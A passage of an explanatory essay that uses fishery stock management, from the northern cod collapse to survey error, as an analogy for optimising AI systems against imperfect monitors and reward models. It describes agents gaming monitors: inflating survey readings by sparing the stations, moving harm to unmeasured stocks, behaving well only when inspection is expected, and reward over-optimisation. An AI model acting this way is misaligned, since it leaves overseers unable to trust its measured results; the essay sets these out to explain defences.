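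Li and Shi recommend penalising specific actions that a program can verify, never a lack of progress, and keeping the task reward as the main incentive. They pair each penalty with a credit for the correct action and show the model a few examples of it, since the model can't earn a credit for something it never tries. They also advise against letting a model judge violations. In one test with a judge that caught every violation but also raised some false alarms, the agent committed 0.94 violations per episode and completed no tasks. Fixed rules brought violations down to 0.38 per episode.

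Li and Shi's method needs a change before designers apply it to a stock. It reduces the penalties to zero once the model reliably follows the rules. This is reasonable for the rules they study, which don't affect whether the task succeeds. But a fishing agent gives up catch to conserve fish, so if its designers remove the penalty and keep training it, the agent has a reason to start depleting the stock again.

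The results also need independent confirmation. Li works for Pine AI, which sells agents for phone calls and customer service. According to the paper, a coding agent planned and ran the experiments and wrote the text under the researchers' direction.

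## How can a hidden decline be detected before returns fall?

A floor, a budget or a penalty can protect fish only if someone can tell how many there are. Managers can't count the fish in the sea, so they often estimate the stock from catch per unit of effort, such as the tonnes a boat lands per day at sea. This should give an earlier warning than the total catch, which a fleet can keep up by fishing for longer. But in one of the best-known fishery collapses, catch rates rose in part of the fishing grounds while the stock was shrinking.

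### The northern cod

The cod stock off Newfoundland and Labrador collapsed around 1990, and Canada closed the commercial fishery in 1992. Throughout the decline, research ships towed nets through the area and weighed the cod in each tow. *Spatial and temporal variation in the density of northern cod* reports that between 1981 and 1992, the share of tows with less than 100 kg of cod rose gradually from 76 to 97 per cent, while the share with 100 to 500 kg fell from 22 to 2 per cent. But the share with more than 500 kg stayed at about 1.5 per cent until 1992, when it dropped to zero. A skipper who knew where to find the densest groups would have seen little sign of the decline before then.

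The paper explains this with a model in which a small, constant number of dense groups draw in fish from the sparser waters around them. Fishing empties the surroundings first, and the remaining cod become easier to catch as their numbers fall.

In *Distribution shifts and overfishing the northern cod (Gadus morhua)*, Rose, deYoung and colleagues (2000) argue that many of the northern cod moved south. Cod caught in the south in the early 1990s could produce as much natural antifreeze as northern cod and had as many vertebrae. Rose and colleagues attribute the move to climate, changes in the capelin that cod eat, and the effects of long-term fishing on the cod's behaviour. *Spatial and temporal variation in the density of northern cod* finds no such shift and names overfishing as the only significant cause of the collapse. In both accounts, the cod became more vulnerable to fishing as the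 stock declined.

Independent surveys can also miss a decline. Rose and colleagues report that all the indices in the south, including those from acoustic and trawl surveys, rose while the stock declined. A survey has to cover the stock's whole range, or it may record fish moving into the surveyed area as growth.

According to *Temporal changes in harvesting dynamics*, inshore fishermen reported that their catch rates fell by 40 per cent with traps and 75 per cent with gillnets over twelve years. They had also switched to larger traps and smaller meshes and left their nets in the water for longer, so the fish stock had probably declined by more than the catch rates.

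### An index that falls too slowly

Fisheries scientists use the term hyperstability for a catch rate that stays high while the stock declines. A simple version is

index = constant × stock^0.3

With an exponent of 1, the index would fall in proportion to the stock. With an exponent of 0.3, losing 80 per cent of the stock lowers the index by only 38 per cent, because 0.2^0.3 is 0.62. When the index has fallen by 10 per cent, the stock has fallen by 30 per cent, and when the index has halved, the stock has fallen by 90 per cent.

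The table applies this to the fleet that catches 120 tonnes a year. Suppose catch per trip depends on how densely the fish gather, and the area they occupy shrinks as their numbers fall. Area times density gives the stock, so the area must be proportional to stock^0.7. Both measurements start at 100.

| Year | Stock (tonnes) | Catch (tonnes) | Catch per trip | Area occupied |
|---|---|---|---|---|
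| 1 | 500 | 120 | 100 | 100 |
| 4 | 439 | 120 | 96 | 91 |
| 7 | 371 | 120 | 91 | 81 |
| 10 | 280 | 120 | 84 | 67 |
| 12 | 194 | 120 | 75 | 52 |
| 13 | 137 | 120 | 68 | 40 |
| 14 | 64 | 88 | 54 | 24 |

If the managers close the fishery once catch per trip has fallen by a fifth, they act at the start of year twelve, with 194 tonnes left. If they applied the same rule to the area, they would close it in year eight, with 344 tonnes left. With an exact count of the fish, they would close it in year six.

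*The illusion of plenty* (Erisman, Allen and colleagues, 2011) describes hyperstability in southern California's recreational fisheries for barred sand bass and kelp bass. Anglers there target fish that gather to spawn, and their catch rates masked the collapse of both stocks.

To work out the exponent, managers need to compare catch rates with another measurement of the stock. Harley, Myers and Dunn assembled 297 series of catch rates, each paired with abundance estimates from research trawls, and fitted a curve of this kind to test whether catch rates are proportional to abundance.

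Better equipment can hide a decline even if the exponent is 1. If the stock shrinks by 5 per cent a year while each boat becomes 5 per cent more effective, after ten years the stock has fallen by 40 per cent but the catch rate by only about 2 per cent. Pinhorn found in *Catchability in Some of the Major Groundfish Fisheries* that the share of fish caught per unit of effort off eastern Canada rose as fishing technology improved. That share did not correlate with survey estimates of abundance, so equipment seems to have mattered more than stock size in those data.

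### Slower recovery as a warning

Managers can also watch how a stock fluctuates. Near a tipping point, many systems take longer to recover from small shocks, an effect called critical slowing down. Suppose the stock's deviation from its usual level follows the rule

next deviation = a × current deviation + new shock

where a = e^(−recovery rate). The correlation between each deviation and the next, called the autocorrelation, is equal to a. The variance of the deviations is the variance of the shocks divided by 1 − a². If the recovery rate falls from 0.5 to 0.1 per step, the autocorrelation rises from 0.61 to 0.90 and the variance becomes about 3.5 times as large. Boettiger and Hastings (2012), in *Quantifying Limits to Detection of Early Warning for Critical Transitions*, use a model in which shocks arrive continuously, and there the same slowdown makes the variance five times as large.

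The running example has a tipping point at a catch of 100 tonnes a year. With a quota of 75 tonnes, the stock settles at 750 tonnes, and a small deviation shrinks by 20 per cent a year. If the managers slowly raise the quota to 99 tonnes, the stock settles at 550 tonnes and a deviation shrinks by only 4 per cent a year. The autocorrelation rises from 0.80 to 0.96, and the variance becomes 4.6 times as large. The catch rises throughout, so the managers could not tell from the returns that losing just over 100 tonnes of stock would now start a collapse.

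Survey errors can hide this signal. If yearly shocks are typically 20 tonnes, the stock's own fluctuations grow from about 33 to 71 tonnes as the stock falls from 750 to 550 tonnes. A survey with a typical error of 30 per cent is off by about 225 tonnes at the higher level and 165 at the lower. The estimates would therefore vary less as the stock approached the tipping point.

The signal also takes a long time to measure. Even with twenty exact yearly counts before the slowdown and twenty after it, the estimated rise in autocorrelation from 0.61 to 0.90 would have a standard error of about 0.2. Chance could easily hide the rise or produce a similar one in a stable stock.

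### False alarms and missed collapses

Boettiger and Hastings point out that researchers had tested warning signals mainly on systems already known to be approaching a transition. Such tests can't show how often a signal appears in a stable system. Suppose an alarm sounds for 80 per cent of stocks approaching collapse and for 20 per cent of stable stocks. If 5 stocks in 100 are approaching collapse, it will sound for 4 of them and for 19 stable ones.

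The usual statistics can produce false alarms too. Researchers often calculate the variance or autocorrelation in a moving window, then test whether the result is rising. Neighbouring windows share most of their data, but the standard test assumes independent values. With enough data, the test will give a significant trend even when there is no real warning.

Boettiger and Hastings propose fitting two models to the data, one of a stable system and one of a system moving steadily towards a tipping point. They measure how much better the second model fits, then repeat the measurement on 500 series simulated from each model. For any alarm threshold, the stable model's simulations give the rate of false alarms, and the other model's give the rate of missed collapses. Common indicators had high error rates even under favourable assumptions, and comparing the models did better. A neural network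 trained to recognise approaching collapses needs the same kind of test, and its error rates apply only to systems like those in its training data.

Some collapses come without such warning. A large shock or an unlucky run of small ones can push a stock past its threshold, or conditions can change too quickly for a trend to appear. The fleet that catches 120 tonnes a year, for example, takes more than the stock's peak regrowth from the first year. The stock therefore has no stable level to return to, and monitoring for slower recovery starts too late.

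### A margin for measurement error

When managers know roughly how large their errors are, they can demand a higher estimate before they allow fishing. Suppose the survey error is lognormal, meaning that the logarithm of the estimate varies around the logarithm of the true stock in a bell curve. For 95 per cent confidence that the true stock is above a floor, managers with no other information need

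estimate ≥ floor × e^(1.645 × error)

With a floor of 400 tonnes and an error of 30 per cent, the required estimate is about 655 tonnes. The last column of the table gives the yearly regrowth if the true stock equals the required estimate.

| Survey error | Estimate needed (tonnes) | Regrowth at that stock (tonnes) |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 472 | 99.7 |
| 15% | 512 | 99.9 |
| 30% | 655 | 90 |
| 36% | 723 | 80 |
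| 50% | 910 | 33 |

*Resolving the measurement uncertainty paradox in ecological management* (2018) cites early estimates of fisheries error as high as 50 per cent and a later average of about 36 per cent. With errors that large, the margin means forgoing a lot of fish, but better measurement reduces the loss. Averaging four independent surveys halves a 30 per cent error, which reduces the required estimate from 655 to 512 tonnes and raises the sustainable catch by about 10 tonnes a year.

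The 95 per cent figure applies to a single decision. If the stock stayed at 400 tonnes for ten years, there would be a 40 per cent chance that at least one yearly estimate exceeded 655 tonnes.

A margin also does little against an error that is always in the same direction. Suppose the catch rate varies with the stock raised to the power 0.3, but managers assume it is proportional to the stock. If they calibrated their estimate when the sea held 1,000 tonnes, they will estimate 655 tonnes when only 244 remain. Averaging more catch rates would not correct this error.

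### Using past measurements

Managers can often recognise an implausible estimate by comparing it with earlier ones. Suppose previous surveys suggest a stock of 500 tonnes with an error of 15 per cent, and a new survey with an error of 30 per cent suggests 750. Because the new survey has twice the error, it gets a quarter of the weight of the earlier evidence, and the combined estimate is about 542 tonnes. A manager who wants 500 tonnes to remain after the year's regrowth and catch would take 325 tonnes using the new survey alone, but only 141 using the combined estimate. If the true stock is 500 tonnes, the larger catch leaves 275 and the smaller one leaves 459.

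A partially observed Markov decision process extends this to planning. The agent keeps a belief, which is a probability for each possible stock size, and updates it after every catch and measurement. It then chooses the catch with the best expected long-run result, given that belief and what it expects to learn later.

Earlier theory implied, strangely, that managers should catch more fish when their measurements are less certain. *Resolving the measurement uncertainty paradox* traces this result to simplifying assumptions. One influential analysis, for example, assumed that managers know exactly how many fish remain after each harvest, which removes most of the measurement error.

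The paper compares three policies in 100 simulated runs of a logistic fishery, with measurement errors of up to 15 per cent. The first is to catch everything above a fixed stock level, which is optimal if managers can measure the stock exactly. With larger errors, this policy drove many of the stocks extinct. The second is to fish at 80 per cent of the rate that would give the maximum sustainable yield. It withstood measurement error better, but random variation in growth pulled the stock well below target. The third policy, based on beliefs, kept the average stock near the target and produced the highest yield.

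The policy that allows for errors also did well when there were none. Overestimating the error is therefore much safer than ignoring it. Overfishing can drive a stock extinct, while an overcautious manager loses some catch but can correct the mistake later. However, all three policies used the correct growth model, which real managers also have to estimate.

### Learned policies and simple rules

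Reinforcement learning can find a harvest policy without a formula for regrowth, as long as it has a simulator. It works well when the agent observes the stock exactly. The agent that Lapeyrolerie and colleagues trained would have set the Argentine hake quota below the actual catch in every year of the record and eventually closed the fishery, though nobody can know whether the hake would have recovered.

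Researchers also trained an agent to keep an ecosystem from crossing a tipping point while its environment slowly got worse. The agent did nothing when the ecosystem was far from the tipping point and sharply increased its conservation effort near it. It did better than a policy that exactly offset each year's deterioration, which left the ecosystem too vulnerable to chance events.

Montealegre-Mora, Lapeyrolerie and colleagues (2023), in *Pretty darn good control*, compared learned policies with simple standard rules in four simulated fisheries. With one species, the learned policy converged on the best simple rule. With three interacting species, it did no better than the simple rules when the fleet caught one species, but it outperformed them when the fleet caught two. Here too, the agent could measure every population exactly.

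Measurement error makes the advantage less clear. *Using machine learning to inform harvest control rule design* simulates walleye, a freshwater fish, in Alberta lakes, with a typical error of 10 per cent in each measurement. The simulated population has 20 age groups and occasionally produces a very large number of young in a single year. The researchers scored each policy on the total weight of the catch and, separately, on trophy fishing, where only fish over ten years old count.

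| Policy | Score for total catch | Score for trophy fishing |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed share of the stock | 237 | 96 |
| Canada's default precautionary rule | 229 | 91 |
| Precautionary rule with optimised settings | 253 | 89 |
| Learned from stock weight | 250 | 93 |
| Learned from stock weight and mean fish weight | 249 | 127 |

For total catch, a well-tuned simple rule is as good as a neural network, because the differences between them are about the size of the normal variation between runs. Mean fish weight helped only with trophy fishing, though the researchers had expected it to help with every goal. The agent used it to wait until a large generation had grown up. The learned policies used only the current year's measurements, so the comparison doesn't show what an agent that remembers earlier surveys could achieve.

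Without a reliable simulator, an agent has to learn from past records. In *Model-based offline reinforcement learning for sustainable fishery management*, Ju, Kurniawati and colleagues (2023) fitted a model to simulated records of catch and effort, then computed a policy based on beliefs about the stock. The policy achieved 85 per cent of the best possible value even with noisy, incomplete records and the wrong type of growth model, as long as past effort had varied enough. When effort had varied little and the fishery had random shocks, the policies were often poor.

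Very different fisheries can have the same steady catch record. In both fisheries below, the same fleet catches 96 tonnes every year. The last two rows give the catch that each fishery would eventually settle at after a change in fishing effort.

| | Fishery A | Fishery B |
|---|---|---|
| Growth rate | 0.4 | 0.8 |
| Carrying capacity (tonnes) | 1,000 | 750 |
| Stock (tonnes) | 400 | 600 |
| Yearly catch (tonnes) | 96 | 96 |
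| Catch with 50% more effort | 36 | 126 |
| Catch with half the effort | 84 | 54 |

Increasing fishing effort would show which fishery it is, but it would severely deplete fishery A. Halving the effort would also show which it is, and would only sacrifice some catch. The difference would begin to show within a few years.

An agent may learn less well when it can't see the full state. *Learning Suffers More Than the Policy Class Under Partial Observability* (Gözel, 2026) analyses a control problem in which the best policy available to the agent performs only 10.4 per cent worse than a controller that sees everything. The learning algorithm settled on a policy 35 per cent worse than that best available policy, because it treated the effects of the hidden variable as features of its own value estimates. Looking further ahead before relying on those estimates removed the problem. A poor result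 from a learned policy therefore doesn't prove that the measurements were too weak to support a good one, though the study's figures may not carry over to a fishery.

### What makes an indicator lead the returns

A useful indicator changes before the catch does, and by enough to distinguish the change from noise. Suppose managers survey the fishery every year with an error of 30 per cent, and set an alarm to sound when the estimate falls below 305 tonnes, so that a stable stock of 500 tonnes triggers it in only 5 per cent of years. With the fleet that catches 120 tonnes, the chance that the alarm has sounded is 51 per cent by the sixth survey and 95 per cent by the tenth. For a stable stock, the chance of a false alarm by the same surveys is 26 and 40 per cent. If the managers close the fishery in year ten, 280 tonnes are left and the stock needs three years to recover to more than 500.

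An indicator gives earlier warning if it measures something that later returns depend on. Chilean sea bass, for example, take at least eight years to mature, so a count of young fish gives information about the breeding stock years in advance. The sparse waters around the northern cod's dense groups also provided an early sign of decline, because they emptied while the best catches were still normal. An indicator that follows the harvesters to wherever fish remain does not give this early warning.

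Some early signs of decline are ambiguous. The mean weight of fish drops when a fleet removes the older ones, but also after an unusually good breeding year. A manager who sees only the mean weight might therefore close a fishery whose stock is about to grow. Counts of fish by age would distinguish the two cases, because overfishing reduces the number of old fish, while a good breeding year adds young ones.

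Designers also need to check the indicator against the stock from time to time, since the relation between them can change. In the cod fishery, it changed as cod gathered in different places and fleets improved their equipment. An agent rewarded for a healthy indicator may also raise the indicator without raising the stock. Even the first check is difficult for stocks such as trust and skill, which have no equivalent of a research trawl.

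## What happens when a system is optimised against the monitor?

A survey can track a fish stock accurately for years and stop doing so once people act on its readings. This can happen if designers reward a fishing agent for a good reading, or if they never show the agent the reading but train many agents and keep the one with the best reading. The economist Charles Goodhart observed that statistical regularities in monetary policy tended to collapse once governments used them for control. *Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026) credits the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern with the familiar version of Goodhart's law, that a measure which becomes a target ceases to be a good measure.

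Suppose a research boat tows its nets at twenty fixed stations every year, and managers scale up the catch to estimate the whole stock. While the fleet fishes evenly across the sea, the estimate is right on average, with a typical error of 50 tonnes. Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, distinguish four ways such a measure can fail when it is optimised.

| Form | How the survey could fail |
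|---|---|
| Regressional | The best reading among many policies is partly luck |
| Extremal | The highest readings come from unusual conditions, such as fish crowding around the stations, in which the usual relation between reading and stock no longer holds |
| Causal | The agent stops fishing near the stations, which raises the reading much more than the stock |
| Adversarial | A fishing firm with its own aims learns how managers use the reading and releases farmed fish at the stations before the boat arrives |

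These forms often occur together. To choose a remedy, designers need to know whether the reading was favourable by chance, the agent changed the reading without helping the fish stock, or the agent moved the damage to a stock that nobody measures.

### Lucky readings

Suppose designers train 1,000 policies, each of which leaves 250 tonnes of fish when the designers want 500. They survey the result of each policy once and keep the policy with the highest reading. The survey errors are independent and follow a bell curve.

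| Policies compared | Expected best reading (tonnes) | Chance that at least one reads above 400 tonnes |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 250 | 0.1% |
| 10 | 327 | 1.3% |
| 100 | 375 | 13% |
| 1,000 | 412 | 74% |

Among ten policies, the best reading is expected to understate the harm by about 1.5 standard deviations of the survey's error, or 77 tonnes. Among 1,000, the expected understatement is about 3.2 standard deviations, or 162 tonnes. No policy has tampered with anything and the survey is as accurate as before, but choosing the best reading from more policies tends to select a larger error.

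The search does some good if the policies really differ. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, give the formula for normally distributed values and errors. The share of the apparent gain that is real is

variance of the true values / (variance of the true values + variance of the errors)

If the stocks that the 1,000 policies leave vary around 250 tonnes with a standard deviation of 50, the same as the survey's error, the highest reading is expected to be about 479 tonnes and the actual stock behind it about 365. On average, half of the apparent gain over 250 tonnes is real. The chosen policy is much better than average, but designers who want 400 tonnes will wrongly think they have them. Manheim and Garrabrant say this kind of divergence is unavoidable with any inexact measure.

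Surveying the chosen policy again corrects most of the mistake, because the new survey's error is unrelated to why the designers chose that policy. In the example with 1,000 equally harmful policies, the second reading would average 250 tonnes.

### Changing the reading but not the stock

A fresh survey doesn't help if the agent has acted on the stations themselves. Suppose the agent leaves the 5 per cent of the sea around them unfished, so that fish there stay as dense as in a stock of 500 tonnes, and thins out the rest to half that density. The true stock is then about 263 tonnes, but the survey will give 500 however often the boat goes back.

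The agent doesn't need to intend deception. If the reading is part of its reward, training favours whatever raises the reading with the least loss of other reward, and sparing a twentieth of the sea gives up less catch than sparing all of it. Manheim and Garrabrant call the purest case metric manipulation, in which someone changes the measure directly and nothing else, like a teacher who alters grades. They also describe the cobra effect, named after a story about colonial India in which the British authorities supposedly paid for dead cobras, people bred cobras to collect the money, and the number of snakes rose above what it had been before.

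Fishery statistics provide a human case. Watson and Pauly's *Systematic Distortions in World Fisheries Catch Trends* (2001) compared the catches that countries reported with those a statistical model predicted for their waters. For 1999, China reported about 10.1 million tonnes, while the model predicted about 5.5 million. Watson and Pauly pointed out that Chinese officials tended to be promoted when production in their areas rose, so the people supplying the figures gained from inflating them. The world's catch appeared to be growing in the reported figures, but the corrected figures showed it falling since the late 1980s. The correction is also an estimate, but it came from information that the officials did not control.

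### Moving the damage elsewhere

An agent can also keep the surveyed stock healthy by using up another one. Suppose cod and another species live in the same waters, and the boat surveys only the cod. Each stock starts at 500 tonnes and follows the growth rule of the running example. The agent must land 160 tonnes of fish a year, with at most 120 tonnes from either species. It looks one year ahead and gets more reward when the cod reading is higher, so it takes 40 tonnes of cod and 120 tonnes of the other species.

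The cod grow from 500 tonnes to nearly 880 by the fourteenth year, when the other species runs out. An even split of 80 tonnes each could have continued indefinitely. The survey is completely accurate, so a better net or a second boat would not reveal the problem. The designers have left an attribute out of the objective, as in the model of Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell. Only a measurement of the second species would show the loss.

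### When to stop training

*Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Hayman and colleagues, 2024) explains geometrically why the true reward often rises before it falls. The paper represents each policy by how often it takes each action in each state, with later steps discounted. The possible policies form a many-sided solid, and each reward function has a direction in which its score rises fastest. If the angle between the proxy's direction and the true reward's direction is less than 90 degrees, an agent that starts inside the solid and moves in the proxy's direction increases both rewards.

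Eventually the agent reaches a face of the solid and can't go further in that direction, so it turns and moves along the face. This still raises the proxy, but more slowly. If the new direction is more than 90 degrees from the true reward's direction, the true reward starts to fall. Each further face forces another turn, which could also make the true reward fall.

The stopping rule follows from the same picture. If designers know that the angle between the proxy and the true reward is at most θ, they should stop when

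proxy gain per unit of change in the policy < sin θ × the gain in the proxy's own direction

With θ = 30 degrees, the agent stops once each unit of change brings less than half of the full gain. At that point its path is more than 60 degrees from the proxy's direction. If the true reward's direction is 30 degrees from the proxy's on the side away from the path, it is more than 90 degrees from the path, so the true reward could already be falling. With θ = 10 degrees, the agent can continue until each unit of change brings only 17 per cent of the full gain.

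Karwowski and colleagues tested this in small simulated worlds, such as grids and branching trees, with proxies that mixed the true reward with a random one. The true reward rose and then fell in 19.3 per cent of 30,400 experiments. The stopping rule always prevented the fall, but it lost between 10 and 44 per cent of the reward on average, depending on the environment. It stops optimisation as soon as any possible true reward within the angle could fall, even if the actual one would have kept rising. If the designers underestimate the angle, the agent may do as much harm as it would without the rule.

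In the fishery, designers could estimate the angle by counting the fish properly under a few different policies and comparing the counts with the survey. But an angle measured under ordinary fishing might be far too small if the agent later learns to avoid fishing at the survey stations.

### What happened with learned reward models

Researchers have used language models to measure the same rise and fall in more detail. Developers often train a reward model, a network that predicts which of two answers people would prefer, and then optimise a language model for its score. Human judgements are expensive, so Gao and colleagues used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of people. They trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on its choices and then optimised language models for the smaller models' scores.

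They used two methods. One was reinforcement learning, and the other was to generate n answers and keep the one with the highest score, which is the same kind of selection as picking a policy by its survey reading. They measured how far a method had moved from the original model by the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence between the two, which for the best of n answers is

log n − (n − 1)/n

For the best of 1,000 answers, this is about 5.9. If d is the square root of the divergence, the true score follows

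best of n: d × (α − β × d)

reinforcement learning: d × (α − β × log d)

where α and β are constants fitted to the data. With the best of n, the true score peaks at d = α/2β and is back where it started at twice that distance, while the proxy score keeps rising. Gao and colleagues chose the first formula from data on up to 1,000 answers, and it then correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000.

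They interpret α as reflecting the loss to noise, and attribute most of the eventual fall, which β describes, to answers unlike any the reward model had learned from. If longer answers were usually better in its training data, for example, it may go on rewarding length after the extra words have stopped helping. Larger reward models and more comparisons improved the result, although fewer than about 2,000 comparisons barely helped. A larger language model gained less from the optimisation but didn't over-optimise more.

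Penalising KL divergence from the original model had the same effect on the true score as stopping early. At a given divergence, the penalised model had a higher proxy score but no higher true score. Gao and colleagues caution that this may depend on their training settings. A safe limit on KL divergence for one method also doesn't carry over to another, because reinforcement learning moved much further from the original model than selection did for the same improvement.

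In 2023, Moskovitz and colleagues used the peak as a constraint. *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025) describes how to apply their method to a single reward model. The first step is to optimise without restraint, score the results with the more trusted model and note the proxy score at which the true score peaks. The second is to train again, using Lagrange multipliers to hold the proxy score at that level while keeping the language model as close as possible to the original. In the fishery, this would mean aiming for a survey reading of, say, 520 tonnes and giving no reward for anything higher. Finding the peak requires true scores from well beyond it, which are easy to get when a model supplies them but with a real stock would require running the fishery down once.

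Other remedies improve the reward model. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) combines several reward models, so that an answer has to score well with more than one. The same idea works for surveys if their errors are independent. Averaging four surveys halves the error, which would lower the expected overstatement among 1,000 policies from 162 tonnes to 81. If all four boats visited the same stations, averaging wouldn't help with the unfished ones. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) lists two further approaches, accounting for the reward model's uncertainty and retraining it. Gao and colleagues calculated, under simplifying assumptions, that retraining on fresh judgements k times during optimisation raises the final true score by β × d × log k. Retraining doesn't recover the part of the score lost to noise.

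Over-optimisation still occurs without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) examined methods that train a language model directly on people's choices and found that the formula for reinforcement learning fitted them too. Correcting for answer length did not stop the over-optimisation and may have made it worse.

### Tests that wear out

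Designers can keep some data out of training and use them only to check the finished system. But each check reveals something about those data, and if the designers use what they learn, later checks become less informative.

Suppose a program is tested on 1,000 past cases and must predict whether the stock rose or fell in each. Programs that guess at random get 50 per cent right on average. If an engineer tries 1,000 of them and keeps the best, it will score about 55 per cent. If the engineer instead reverses the predictions of every program that scored below half, then takes the majority prediction of all 1,000 for each case, the score rises to about 79 per cent. The same method with only 100 programs scores about 60 per cent. On new cases, the best single program and both majority predictions would still be right only about half the time.

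The vote does well because each score carries a little information about the right answers to these particular cases, and the vote combines that information. Gao and colleagues regard this kind of overfitting as a special case of Goodhart's law. A team that revises its system after each test result does something similar, though less deliberately. Public benchmarks for AI models are overfitted in this way too, and *Why machines will still not rule the world* adds two further causes: training data that contain the test's items, and developers who report only their better results.

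Dwork, Feldman and colleagues proposed a remedy in *The Reusable Holdout* (2015). Analysts can query the held-out data only through a program. When they ask how well a model does, the program compares the model's scores on the training data and the held-out data. If the two are close, it returns the training score, from which the analysts learn almost nothing about the held-out cases. If they differ by more than a threshold, it returns the held-out score with random noise added and deducts one from a budget. When the budget is gone, the analysts need new data. A held-out test is therefore a depletable stock too, and this method protects it with the kind of budget described earlier for fish.

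### Defences for a monitor

*Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) advises developers not to rely on a high reward-model score and to check the final system with human judgements kept out of training. The equivalent in the fishery is a second, independent survey that neither the agent nor its training uses. Such a check still becomes part of the selection process if the designers discard every policy that fails it and keep training new ones until one passes.

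This matters more when good policies are rare. Suppose one policy in 1,000 leaves 500 tonnes of fish, the rest leave 250, and a policy passes if an audit with a standard error of 50 tonnes measures more than 400. Nearly all the good policies pass and very few of the bad ones do, but the bad ones are so numerous that they make up 58 per cent of those that pass. Requiring a second, independent audit reduces their share to about 0.2 per cent. Designers should therefore reserve at least one measurement for the policy they finally choose. If that policy fails, they need to find out why before training more.

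Random inspection works better against an agent that tries to influence the reading. If the survey boat chooses new stations at random every year, the agent can't avoid fishing there in advance, and the survey in the earlier example gives about 263 tonnes on average instead of 500. Occasional inspections can also make manipulation a net loss for the agent. If a trick gains the agent 20 tonnes of catch a year and the agent loses 200 tonnes when inspectors find it, inspecting more than one year in ten is enough if inspectors always recognise the trick. If they recognise it only half the time, they have to inspect more than one year in five. An agent that can tell when an inspection is coming may behave well only then.

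Direct measurement is harder to exploit. Draining a pond and weighing the fish gives a smaller error than towing nets, so optimisation has less chance to favour plans whose readings are high by luck, and the agent can raise the reading only by keeping more fish. Direct measurement is often too expensive or destructive to do every year, so its best use is probably to audit the cheaper monitor. It also doesn't protect a stock that nobody thought to measure.

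Designers can also limit how hard they optimise, by comparing ten policies instead of 1,000, stopping training early or capping the rewarded reading. These limits don't depend on knowing where the monitor is weak, so they are useful against errors nobody has identified, including damage to unmeasured stocks. However, they reduce performance and offer little protection when the harmful strategy is easy to find. For example, an agent may learn to spare twenty stations very early in training.

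### Is failure inevitable?

Some recent papers argue that better monitors can't solve the problem. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (Maier, Maier and David, 2025) starts from the fact that no trained system meets its objective exactly, because models, data and computing power are finite. The objective also never captures exactly what its designers want. Maier and colleagues conclude that harm under continued optimisation is a "plausible default" for general-purpose AI. Since nobody can locate in advance the point where further optimisation becomes harmful, they call for a limit on optimisation.

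*On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) proves that the outcome of optimising an imperfect measure depends critically on the tail of its error, meaning how likely very large errors are. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (Majka and El-Mhamdi, 2025) shows that if the goal and the error are both normally distributed and the goal varies more, optimising the measure keeps improving the goal without limit. When the two are independent and the goal has four times the variance of the error, the goal accounts for 80 per cent of a very high reading on average. Among policies with very high readings, comparing the readings gives almost no information about which policy is better, but the group as a whole keeps improving as optimisation continues.

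Majka and El-Mhamdi also construct a case where optimisation drives the goal down to its minimum. Very large errors are fairly common in this case and tend to occur where the goal is low. A survey would have this problem if its largest overestimates came from nearly empty seas. The outcome depends on how the error depends on the goal, as well as on the relative thickness of the tails, which Maier and colleagues treat as the main factor. In Majka and El-Mhamdi's example, the goal falls faster when the error's tail is thinner.

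Maier and colleagues are more convincing when they say that designers can't know these distributions if they can't write down the goal. That fairly describes an assistant meant to satisfy human preferences in general. But people can count a fish stock, at some expense, and see how the monitor's errors are distributed.

Marklund and colleagues' catastrophe result requires stronger assumptions. It gives a minimum amount of information that an objective must contain to be safe, which grows as safe outcomes become rarer and as any particular outcome becomes harder to bring about. The main theorem assumes that knowing the value of one outcome doesn't help to predict the value of another. In the fishery, an agent that knew an empty sea was bad could infer nothing about a sea with one tonne of fish. Marklund and colleagues acknowledge this limitation and analyse groups of outcomes that share the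 same value. They argue that the required information would still be enormous, but they leave other kinds of generalisation to future work.

They also prove that a limited optimiser can do better than no optimisation, even with very little information about the designers' aims. They call this Goldilocks' law. It guarantees that a suitable objective and level of optimisation pressure exist, but does not give designers a way to find them.

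Wang and Huang make a broader claim with a milder consequence. Their proof that agents neglect unmeasured qualities assumes only that some qualities go unmeasured and that the evaluation has some influence on the agent. They add that the gap widens as agents get more tools, because pairs of tools can interact and the number of pairs grows with the square of the number of tools. Suppose each tool needs a check, one pair in ten interacts in a way that needs another, and designers can make only as many checks as there are tools. With 10 tools they cover about 69 per cent of what needs checking, and with 100 tools about 17 per cent.

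That share is a poor guide to the size of the loss, because a hundred unchecked interactions may all be harmless, or just one may wipe out the fish. If the interactions matter because of their effect on fish, a single good count of the fish covers all of them, whichever tools caused the damage. Wang and Huang object that a single score compresses every quality into one number. This is true of an overall rating but is less of a problem for a separate measurement of one stock.

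Experiments don't show that optimising a proxy always lowers the true reward. In more than four-fifths of Karwowski and colleagues' runs, the true reward never fell. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) likewise states that optimisation doesn't make every proxy harmful, and that designers need to validate a proxy under the optimisation pressure it will face. For a fish survey, this means checking it against a real count after the agent has trained on it, because its record under ordinary fishing shows only that it worked before anyone had a reason to manipulate it.

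Such checks may become harder to trust as agents improve. Wang and Huang conjecture that above some level of capability, an agent gains more from making itself difficult to evaluate than from doing better work, but they give only a partial argument, not a proof. Experiments by Gao and colleagues can't settle the question because the models they used were too weak to manipulate a reward model deliberately. Gao and colleagues warn that their formulas may not hold for models that can.

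## Which non-physical stocks can AI systems use up?

Only some of what people mean when they say that AI systems deplete trust, skill or attention is a stock. Something is a stock here if it persists from one period to the next, use lowers it, recovery takes time, and later returns depend on it. A user's free time this evening is not a stock, because unused minutes don't carry over to tomorrow. The user's willingness to look at what a service shows is a stock if a week of bad recommendations makes the user ignore good ones for the next month.

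### Blindness to advertisements

Users who keep seeing poor advertisements learn to ignore good ones too. Google's researchers call this ads blindness and the opposite change sightedness. The stock is users' tendency to click on advertisements, and the returns are Google's revenue from clicks.

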